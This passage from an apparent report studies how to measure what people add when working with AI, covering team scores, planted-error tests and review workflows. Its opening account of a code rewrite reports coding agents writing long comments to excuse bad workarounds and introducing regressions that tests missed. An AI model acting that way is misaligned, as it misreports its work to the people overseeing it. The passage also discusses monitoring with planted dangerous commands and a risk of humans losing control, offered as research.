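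The tests and AI reviewers still missed some errors. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions (features that used to work and then broke), and the team has since fixed them all. In one, the agents copied a necessary step into a debugging check. The line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust removes that check from release versions, so the step never ran in the released program.

If the only measurement were whether the final code passed its tests, it would be easy to conclude that Sumner had added nothing except his approval. His account suggests otherwise:

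- He decided that the rewrite was worth attempting, that the agents should do it all at once, and that they should translate the old code closely so the team could still maintain it.
- He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guides, and had the agents try three files before the other 1,445.
- When agents began overwriting each other's work, he had the process changed to forbid the commands responsible.
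- When agents wrote long comments to excuse bad workarounds, he told the AI reviewers to reject such code.
- He read parts of the code alongside the original, and before merging he checked that the tests were really running and that nothing had skipped them.

Most of this work went into specifying the task and correcting the process that produced the code. It may have mattered more than correcting the code line by line, since one new rule could affect thousands of files, but it leaves little trace in the finished program. It is impossible to tell from Sumner's account how much this work added, because nobody had the agents attempt the rewrite without him. They might have fixed some of the same problems themselves, or produced a program that passed its tests but that his team could not maintain.

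Work with this division of labour is becoming common at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues cite the company's estimate that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the output, but the definition does not require that person to understand the output.

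### The shortage of unaided programmers

Measuring uplift requires programmers who will work without AI, and they are becoming hard to find. *Cyborg evals* quotes a February 2026 update from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they were withholding some tasks from its study because they did not want to do them without AI.

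Withholding tasks from a study can bias the results even if the remaining tasks are assigned at random. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps, the study will find no saving.

Another bias can make the uplift look larger. *Cyborg evals* argues that programmers who have grown used to AI are slower without it than programmers were before AI tools existed. A study that takes the tool away for an afternoon would therefore measure their dependence on it as well as its benefit. *CentaurEval*'s human-alone score may have this problem, since all its participants regularly used coding agents. However, the researchers chose students partly because they still write code unaided in exams.

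Control groups are also hard to keep free of AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running experiments on how language models affect human performance, in software engineering and other fields. The researchers note that participants in a control group can easily open an AI tool anyway, and that AI is now so common in everyday work that it is unclear what working without it should mean. If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift shrinks.

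These problems affect measurements of uplift, but not of the gain over AI alone, because measuring that gain requires no unaided programmers. Running the agent by itself is simple on a benchmark, but *Cyborg evals* points out that on a project such as Bun, somebody still has to write the prompt and build the software that directs the agents. To find out what Sumner added, researchers would first have to decide which of his rules the agents could keep.

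## What a high team score can hide

Suppose three human-AI teams handle the same 1,000 cases with the same AI, which is right on 870. In the first team, the person approves every answer. In the second, the person corrects 60 of the AI's errors but also changes 60 right answers to wrong ones. In the third, the person makes only ten changes of each kind, but corrects grave errors, such as missed cancers, and introduces trivial ones, such as a needless repeat of a blood test. All three teams score 870, the same as the AI alone.

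An accuracy score weights all errors equally, so the first and third teams get the same score. Suppose ten of the AI's 130 errors are grave and the rest are trivial, with a trivial error doing one unit of harm and a grave one doing 100. The first team corrects none of them, which leaves 1,120 units of harm. The third team ends up with 130 trivial errors, or 130 units. The person on the third team has removed almost nine tenths of the harm without changing the score.

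### If the AI gets worse

The AI's accuracy might fall to 60% if, for example, a hospital bought scanners whose images differ from those the AI was trained on. The first team would still approve everything and score 600. The second team previously caught 60 of the AI's 130 errors (46%) and spoiled 60 of its 870 correct answers (7%). If those rates held, it would now catch about 185 of 400 errors, spoil about 41 of 600 correct answers, and score about 743. The table applies the same reasoning to the third team and to an AI that improves.

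| AI accuracy | First team (no overrides) | Second team (60 good, 60 bad) | Third team (10 good, 10 bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 743 | 624 |
| 87% | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| 95% | 950 | 908 | 943 |

The teams tie when the AI is 87% accurate. At that accuracy, the AI is right 6.7 times as often as it is wrong, and the people who override it are 6.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so they fix as many answers as they spoil. With the same habits, they would score higher than the AI alone if it became less accurate, and lower if it became more accurate.

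A test on familiar cases can't distinguish the teams, because they tie on those cases. The score reflects the difference between good and bad overrides but not the number of either. Someone who caught all 130 errors and spoiled 130 correct answers would also score 870, and would score about 910 after the AI's decline. A team that scores 870 on familiar cases could therefore score anywhere from 600 to 910 on the unfamiliar ones. Testing more familiar cases would measure the 870 more precisely without narrowing that range.

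The figure of 743 assumes that people still catch the same share of the AI's errors and spoil the same share of its correct answers. The AI's new errors may be harder for people to spot, since a blurred image can mislead both partners. People may also judge unfamiliar cases less well and spoil more correct answers. The heart-sound trial, in which few physicians mentioned that the AI had got worse, suggests that people may not realise they should be more suspicious. Still, the second team could do somewhat worse than assumed and beat full delegation. If it still spoils 7% of correct answers, it has to catch more than about 10% of the errors. If it spoils twice as many, it has to catch more than about 21%.

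The first team's 600 rests on the same assumption. A person who never overrides an AI that is usually right may be unable to find its errors. But a good judge who has sensibly stopped looking, and would start again after a visible failure, would leave the same record of approvals.

### Reporting habits that hide a missing contribution

Suppose the people in these teams would have scored 780 without the AI. Comparing the teams only with unaided people would then show an uplift of nine percentage points for each team, including the one whose human did nothing. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI was stronger than the people, teams scored below the AI alone on average but still 0.74 standard deviations above unaided people. A journalist could accurately report this result as AI helping people or as people holding AI back.

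As Vaccaro and colleagues accept, uplift is the right measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But the report should claim only that the AI improved people's work, and should not imply that the team did better than the AI alone.

The AI-alone score is often missing in medical research too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025. In diagnosis, 67 studies compared people with and without AI, and 36 of these also reported how the AI performed alone. Of all 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported positive findings, which could mean better accuracy, faster work or merely that users liked the system. Strong and colleagues warn against treating that figure as an estimate of effectiveness. Clinicians who copied every answer from a good AI would also have produced positive findings.

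Hekler and Buettner (2026) argue in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that pressure to publish favours studies in which an AI outperforms doctors over slower work on how the two perform together. Readers may therefore learn from one study that an AI beats doctors and from another that doctors improve with AI, without learning from either study what the doctors contribute.

Averages over users can hide both good and bad contributions. Imagine ten reviewers with 100 cases each, and an AI that is right on 87 of every 100. Five reviewers each correct ten of the AI's errors and overturn two of its right answers, so they score 95. The other five each correct two errors and overturn ten right answers, so they score 79. Together the ten reviewers get 870 cases right, the same as the AI alone. An employer who looked only at the total might conclude that the reviewers made no difference. With individual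 records, the employer could ask the second five to defer to the AI, which would raise the total to 910.

Real reviewers differ from one another too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI distinguished diseased from healthy patients better than 78% of them did, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar warned that giving the AI to everyone could help some physicians and harm others. An average effect near zero may mean that people ignored the AI, or that some improved while others got worse.

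Researchers also sometimes treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equality. The diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues was too small to determine whether the teams scored differently from the AI alone, but their preprint presents the results as showing the value of AI systems that complement clinicians.

The comparison in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* is even weaker. Physicians averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. The team and the AI alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.79), but the AI-alone average comes from five answers, compared with 50 for the team. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that physicians could have lowered the AI's score by as much as 1.6 points or raised it by as much as 1.2.

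Large samples leave some doubt as well. For the second team above, which had 60 good and 60 bad overrides, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over AI alone runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 percentage points. A person who added or subtracted two points could have produced the same result.

### The case for full delegation

If the AI is better than the person, deferring to it serves the patient or client, and a team score equal to the AI's correctly reflects this. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine, such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing treatment.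 They also argue that a physician who stays in the loop to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. It also cites a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Its claim about teams relies on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

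Some of these comparisons make the AI look better than it is. In another study the essay cites, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that some recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI. Two of the co-authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

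The evidence on teams also supports a narrower conclusion than the essay draws. It is a good argument for telling physicians to override the AI less, but a weaker one for removing them. Teams lose accuracy when physicians wrongly override the AI, and a physician who always defers never does this. Removing that physician would save time and money but would not make the diagnoses more accurate.

The law might eventually push physicians in the same direction. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a physician could in principle be liable for failing to use a high-performing AI that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. It also stresses that such systems can be unreliable in real hospitals, which limits any duty to use them.

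Philosophers have offered a more general defence of deference. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that a patient, manager or regulator has good reason to accept a human-AI team's answer when the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate answers in the kind of case at hand. Complementarity is evidence of reliability, because it suggests that the partners correct each other's mistakes, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. No team can outscore a perfect AI, yet a person who defers to one can be part of a reliable process. Two poor partners can also achieve complementarity by scoring slightly better together than either does alone, even if the team is still unreliable.

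On this view, full delegation is not a failure in itself. But the team is then only as reliable as the AI, and its scores measure only the AI's performance on past cases. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want tests under changed conditions, checks on subgroups of patients, user training, and monitoring after each update. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then pursue a narrow measure and neglect these safeguards.

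They also propose counting the cost of complementarity. A gain is efficient only if

*improvement over the better partner − λ × cost of the interaction > 0,*

where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each unit of cost, such as a minute of a specialist's time. A forensic laboratory with a long queue of cases, for example, may reasonably decline to spend an expert's time on tiny gains in accuracy. Applied to the familiar cases alone, however, this formula would count against the second team, because its overrides take time and bring no improvement. Its value appears only when the AI gets worse, so an institution that used the formula would have to include those conditions in its estimate.

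### What else the human might be there for

People who object to full delegation usually want the human to do one of four things: answer for the decision, consider values that the score omits, protect against rare failures, or keep humans in control. Only protecting against failures requires the person to catch the AI's errors. The other three could justify keeping someone who never raises the score, though someone who approves everything unread does none of them well.

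**Accountability.** UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that the clinician's lasting role is to take responsibility for acting under uncertainty and to answer for the result. They add that this "ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome.

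This argument does not require the clinician to be more accurate than the AI. But by its standard, a clinician who signs whatever the AI produces is not meaningfully accountable, even if the team scores perfectly. Clinicians who reason for themselves will sometimes disagree with a better AI, and the team may lose correct answers as a result. When the AI in the earlier example reaches 95%, the second team's overrides lose 42 correct answers per 1,000 cases. Clinicians can avoid much of this loss by judging whether the AI deserves to be followed, deferring on the diagnosis when it does, and concentrating on what to do next.

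Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that holding clinicians accountable can be unfair as well as empty. They imagine a specialist who sees a benign thyroid cyst where an AI has flagged probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and, if the AI was right, liability for a delayed diagnosis. They argue that requiring a clinician to approve the AI's output moves responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. Strong and colleagues likewise found 13 papers that left responsibility with the clinician, while two pointed out that vendors and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision.

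Holding people responsible may not make them more accurate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any answer that differed from the advice.

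| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders appeared when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no clear difference, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 9.8, so the experiment may have missed a sizeable effect. The reminders clearly helped. Physicians who got them revised their answers more often than the control group did. Those who shared responsibility also revised more often, but their accuracy was lower, so the two groups presumably differed in which answers they changed. Liu and Wu give no AI-alone score, so we don't know whether the best group improved on the AI or only came closer to it.

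**Values that the score omits.** Parsons and Rodman point out that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines reflect the people in clinical trials, but many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Suppose an answer key recommends surgery for a frail patient who cares more about staying independent than about living longer. Advising against the operation is scored as a bad override, even though the patient would consider it a good decision. Some of the second team's 60 bad overrides could be like this.

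Here the human does not have to raise the score, and may even lower it, but must improve something that matters to the patient. Researchers can test this by measuring outcomes and asking patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, Ranji calls for such tests because better performance on measurable steps does not always lead to better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI decision-support tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial weakens the case for judging AI by such steps, but it does not show that clinicians supply what the score omits, because they had the AI's support and outcomes still did not improve.

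The American Medical Association (AMA) also defines the physician's role more broadly than accuracy. Its August 2026 framework, summarised in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), lists five lasting responsibilities, including preserving trust through human connection and overseeing the responsible use of technology. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says physicians have to be in the loop. But a physician could fill most of this role, including comforting patients and explaining their options well, while accepting every diagnosis from an AI.

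Other defences of the physician amount to claims about accuracy. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant writing for Advisory Board, recalls intensive-care patients whose scans and measurements showed no change. She felt something was wrong, acted on it, and believes the outcome would have been different had she deferred to the data. She may have noticed signs the instruments missed. But a hospital can't know whether such instincts help overall unless it also counts the times a clinician acted on them and nothing was wrong.

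**Protection against rare failures.** A human reviewer can reduce harm by catching rare, serious errors, even without raising average accuracy. Suppose an AI makes one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 cases, and that mistake does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. A reviewer who has an even chance of catching it, but also makes 100 correct answers wrong, lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. On average, the reviewer still prevents net harm equal to 400 ordinary errors. A test of 1,000 cases would probably miss this benefit, because it has about a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic mistake.

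The benefit outweighs the spoiled answers only if the reviewer has more than a 10% chance of catching the catastrophe. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider it a fragile assumption that busy clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex AI systems. Anthropic's paid testers, who blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, would have barely cleared that threshold, while the automated classifier would have cleared it easily. The risk of rare failures is therefore a reason to have an independent check, which need not be a person.

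**Control.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may lose influence when many institutions delegate to AI at once, even if no AI system disobeys them. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on human work and judgement. For instance, officials can refuse an order, and states need taxes from working citizens. AI could remove that dependence by taking over these functions. The paper describes politicians who formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means.

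Good team scores would not reveal this loss, because each system could be doing its assigned task well. People need not be more accurate than AI for the argument to hold, but they must be able to refuse a recommendation, change the goal or withdraw the system, and their choice must make a difference. A law requiring human approval does not guarantee any of this, since an official who approves everything complies with it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their proposals but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The incentive to get around a limit grows with the value lost by keeping it.

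Their argument is a forecast about whole societies, supported by reasoning and historical analogies rather than measurements of delegation. It does not imply that a radiologist should override a better AI on individual scans. A hospital can delegate every reading and still decide how suspicious a scan must be before a patient is recalled, which patients the AI may assess, and when to stop using it. This control depends on staff understanding the system well enough to make these choices, and on the hospital being able to manage without it.

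## Scoring rules and workflows that test or restore the human contribution

Whether a person's review time is worth paying for depends on what one more minute of it adds to the result. Haupt and Brynjolfsson build this question into their proposal for centaur evaluations. They describe the human-AI team with a production function, the formula economists use to relate a factory's output to its machines and workers:

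*Y = f(K, L)*

Here *Y* is the team score, *K* is the compute budget (for example, how much text the model may process) and *L* is human time in minutes. The AI-alone score is *f(K, 0)* and the human-alone score is *f(0, L)*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also recommends reporting the marginal value of human time, ∂*f*/∂*L*, the change in score per extra minute at a fixed compute budget.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. One reviewer approves every answer, however much time they have, while another checks them. For every 100 minutes of checking, the second reviewer halves the remaining AI errors but also changes one correct answer to a wrong one.

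| Minutes of human time | Score if the reviewer approves everything | Score if the reviewer checks | Change from the last 100 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90.0 | – |
| 100 | 90 | 94.0 | +4.0 |
| 200 | 90 | 95.5 | +1.5 |
| 300 | 90 | 95.8 | +0.3 |
| 400 | 90 | 95.4 | −0.4 |

When the reviewer approves everything, the marginal value of their time is zero throughout, and an employer who wants a better score should spend any extra money on the AI. For the reviewer who checks, the marginal value in correct answers per minute is

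∂*f*/∂*L* = 0.069 × 2^(−*L*/100) − 0.01,

which falls to zero after about 279 minutes. After 400 minutes this team is still 5.4 points ahead of the AI alone, even though the last 100 minutes lowered its score. A positive gain over AI alone therefore doesn't show that the person should spend more time on the task, or even as much as they already do.

To estimate the marginal value of time, researchers have to assign time budgets at random. If people choose their own, they will spend longest on the hardest cases, and extra time will seem to cause errors. If accuracy is about 90%, researchers would need roughly 6,900 cases at each of two time budgets to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point.

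### Counting what people change

Measuring the gain over AI alone takes less grading, because answers the person left unchanged cannot affect it. The gain equals the number of good overrides minus the number of bad ones. Suppose a person changes 300 of the AI's 10,000 answers, so graders have to check only those 300. If 180 changes correct an error, 90 spoil a correct answer and 30 replace one wrong answer with another, the gain is 90 answers, or 0.9 percentage points.

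| Measure | Data it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value of human time | Scores at two or more randomly assigned time budgets | Whether people spent the extra minutes checking |
| Gain over AI alone | The AI's own answers, and the correct answer wherever the person changed one | Whether a gain of zero comes from deference or from overrides that cancel out |
| Counts of good and bad overrides | The same data, with every change sorted by its effect | Errors the person approved, and help they gave before the AI answered, such as a better prompt |
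| Planted-error test | Wrong outputs prepared by the tester, mixed with correct ones | Kinds of error the tester did not think of |

As the trial by Everett and colleagues showed, the software has to record the AI's answer before the AI sees the person's.

Worledge and colleagues, who tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, also report an "amplification multiplier", which divides the uplift by the AI's lead over unaided people. A team that copies the AI gets exactly 1. In their experiment, the average uplift was 5.3 points and the AI's average lead was 4.3, which gives about 1.2. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, who barely improved with an AI that was far ahead of them, would get about 0.1. The multiplier is unstable when the AI and the people score nearly the same, because the divisor is then close to zero.

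### Planted-error tests

Override counts leave out the errors that a person approved, and in ordinary work nobody knows how many there were. Testers can count them if they plant the errors themselves. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and the heart-sound trial fixed the number of wrong AI answers in each block of ten recordings.

The share of planted errors that people catch can be misleading by itself. The expected gain over AI alone is

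*AI error rate × share of errors corrected − AI accuracy × share of correct answers spoiled.*

A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers would raise the score of a 95% accurate AI by 0.1 percentage points, but lower the score of a 99% accurate AI by about 1.6 points. The tester therefore has to include correct outputs in the test and report both rates. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches eight of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 19% to 64%, which is too wide for ranking employees.

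Recording people's unaided answers also helps. In the heart-sound trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, half of the physicians classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly when the AI became less reliable, but the physicians' final answers were then less accurate than their first ones. The researchers needed the first answers to rule out fatigue as the explanation.

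Planting errors also changes the work it is meant to measure. An AI with a 1% error rate makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases, and planting 20 more triples the rate. Reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual because there is more to find. An employer could use this effect deliberately, since planted errors give reviewers a reason to check and show which reviewers are doing so. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors and ignore the rest, and somebody has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss before it reaches a patient or customer.

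### A test with four conditions

Kulveit and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine several of these measures. Developers would work on real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects on GitHub. There would be four conditions: the human alone, the AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two working asynchronously, for example with the AI drafting a fix that the person later revises. The researchers would measure:

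- how many issues each condition resolved, and the quality of the code, judged by test coverage and whether reviewers accepted it;
- how long each issue took;
- how often people accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions, and how often they were right to;
- how well people solved other problems unaided before and after working with the AI.

The human-alone and AI-alone conditions are the baselines for uplift and gain over AI alone. Comparing the two forms of collaboration would show whether people add less when the AI gives them finished work. The AI-alone condition is also easy to run with GitHub issues, because each issue already describes the task.

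The coding studies showed that reviewers' acceptance and test coverage are weak measures of quality, so hidden tests written by someone else would be safer. People also differ in how well they work with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers start by learning to measure that skill. Their experiment is still a proposal.

### Gaming a corrected score

Any of these measures can stop working once pay or rankings depend on it. If an employer pays reviewers for overrides, they will make pointless ones. Paying only for good overrides doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who reversed all 100 yes/no answers from a 95% accurate AI would earn five rewards while cutting the team score to 5%. If the employer also deducts the same amount for each bad override, that reviewer would lose 90 rewards overall. Someone who cannot find the AI's errors then earns most by deferring, which is also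 best for the team score.

A team's gain over the AI alone equals the number of AI errors the person corrects minus the number of correct answers the person spoils. Rewarding people for this gain is fair when they have no say in which AI they work with. When an employer or developer chooses the AI, the same measure favours a weak one. For example, a person who corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers adds 8.4 percentage points to an AI that is 80% accurate, but only 0.6 points to one that is 95% accurate, although the second team is right more often.

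| AI-alone score | Team score | Gain over AI alone | Compared with the 95% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.6% | +13.6 | −11.4 |
| 95% | 95.6% | +0.6 | +0.6 |

Ranking teams by their gain over AI alone would put the worse team first. Comparing every team with the best AI available at the same cost, as in the last column, removes the advantage of choosing a weak AI. The AI-alone run also needs a good prompt, because a careless prompt lowers the baseline as a weaker model would.

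Another way to leave room for a human contribution is to choose tasks that the AI fails, as *CentaurEval* does, but models may learn to solve these tasks as they improve. Choosing tasks this way can also make people appear to contribute when they don't. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, and researchers keep the 300 or so that it fails in one run. The AI would solve about 210 of them in a second run, so a person who only asked it to try again would appear to have contributed about 210 solutions. To avoid this, researchers should use repeated runs to choose the tasks and then measure the AI-alone score in new runs.

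### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One popular workflow for keeping people thinking requires them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts automatic acceptance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which people's accuracy dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance on wrong advice. However, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often disliked the methods that most reduced overreliance, calling them frustrating or cumbersome.

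Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who answered first did worse in the final block than those who saw the AI's answer at once.

Everett and colleagues tested both orders with an AI that clearly outperformed unaided clinicians. Neither order beat the AI alone, and the difference between their total scores could be due to chance. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

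Even if answering first protects people from wrong advice, they may lose more accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of people with and without AI advice. When a person and the AI disagreed, the person rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted correct advice only 34% of the time. At these rates, the 80% accurate person and 95% accurate AI from the earlier example would score 85.7% as a team, more than nine points below the AI alone. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 76, and the person keeps about three of the four that only they get right and accepts about six of the AI's 19 corrections. People might accept more corrections from a 95% accurate AI than from the ones in these datasets, which were right 77% of the time, but the rate would have to rise from 34% to about 83% for the team to match the AI.

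Answering before seeing the AI's answer is still useful for measurement, because it provides a human-alone score from ordinary work. It may also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, according to the paper on the heart-sound trial.

### Combining independent judgements

*Beyond AI advice* also tests a procedure called a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's advice.

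A simulation of the procedure paired people's unaided answers from ten datasets, which contained over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice. The second person was also more likely to side with the AI when it was wrong, but it was wrong much less often than it was right. The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases.

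Whether the procedure beats the AI alone is a separate question. On a yes/no task, the final answer differs from the AI's only if both people disagree with it. Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all three err independently. Then

*gain over AI alone = h²(1 − a) − (1 − h)²a.*

The first term is the chance that both people correctly outvote the AI, and the second is the chance that they wrongly do so. The gain is positive only if the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so they can improve on an AI that is less than about 94% accurate (odds of 16 to 1).

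| AI accuracy | Score of the procedure with 80% accurate people | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.8% | +2.8 |
| 95% | 94.4% | −0.6 |
| 99% | 95.7% | −3.3 |

These figures are optimistic because real people tend to make the same mistakes as each other. If the second person always repeated the first person's answer, the procedure would score 80% however accurate the AI was. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied the procedure to six datasets and found that it scored below the AI alone on all six, even for predicting rearrests, where the AI was only slightly better than people. But it scored 2.3 to 10.4 points higher than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

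The widest accuracy gap in *Beyond AI advice* was on fake hotel reviews, which the AI detected with 87% accuracy and people with 51%. The procedure would score about 69% there under the formula. An organisation legally required to have a person approve each decision could still benefit from the procedure, because it makes better use of the AI than advice does. If only accuracy mattered, the organisation would do better to use the AI's answers directly.

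### Measuring what people know that the AI does not

When a team does worse than the AI alone, the people may have nothing to add, or their knowledge may not be reaching the final answer. To distinguish these cases, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use past cases with known outcomes to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with only the AI's predictions, and how much better with the people's judgements too. The difference is the value of the information that people hold beyond the AI's.

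That value depends on the decision. In the example with the 80% and 95% accurate partners, an ideal decision-maker who has to choose between the two answers would always follow the AI, so the person's answer is worth nothing. If the task is to state a probability, the person's answer becomes useful, because the AI is right 98.7% of the time when the two agree and 82.6% when they disagree. Using this information lowers the expected squared error of the probability by about 10%. A hospital could also use disagreements to decide which cases need another test.

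*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly distinguishes between the value of an AI's information by itself, which benchmarks measure, and its value in combination with a person's own information, which is what benefits the person being assisted.

Guo and colleagues found that radiologists had information that AI models lacked. When five AI models predicted the results of two blood tests from chest X-rays, the radiologists' written reports added information to each model's predictions. In a deepfake experiment, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information and people's judgements about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help contained only 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

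The researchers also tested whether this measure could help in choosing an AI. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs that were about equally accurate. One AI used two house features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, which gave it more information that people lacked. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When its explanations highlighted where it had information that people lacked, the reduction was 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with ordinary explanations. These figures measure uplift over people's solo estimates, not gain over the AI alone, and the researchers had built this information gap into the task.

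### Sending people only part of the work

If people have useful information about only some parts of a task, they could judge those parts and leave the rest to the AI. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on peer review, in which scientists assess papers submitted for publication. They divided a review into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI rates every aspect and a person rates only a few. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about an aspect is

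*(effect on the final score)² × variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings do not explain.*

An aspect can matter a great deal without needing a person to judge it. Suppose clarity has an effect of 2 and unexplained variation of 0.01, while originality has an effect of 1.5 and unexplained variation of 0.04. Multiplying the squared effect by the unexplained variation gives 0.04 for clarity and 0.09 for originality, so the person should judge originality. If the AI always rates clarity one point too high, subtracting one point fixes the error.

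The researchers tried to predict the average reviewer score for 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The average error was about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale with GPT-5-mini's ratings alone, and 0.481 with human ratings of all ten aspects. Combining the AI's ratings with human ratings of just three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) reduced the error to 0.475. Choosing aspects at random gave clearly worse results, as did choosing those on which the AI and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree most.

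Selective review therefore beat the AI alone, but the AI was weaker than the human reviewers. When asked directly, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. The test also could not have shown an AI judging papers better than the reviewers as a group, because it treated their average score as the correct answer. No reviewers took part in the test. Instead, a language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, which probably made the results look better than they would be in practice.

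The rule never chose ethics for human review, because few reviewers had mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always have people review such aspects. They also recommend full human reviews of a random sample of papers, which would reveal errors in the parts people normally skip.

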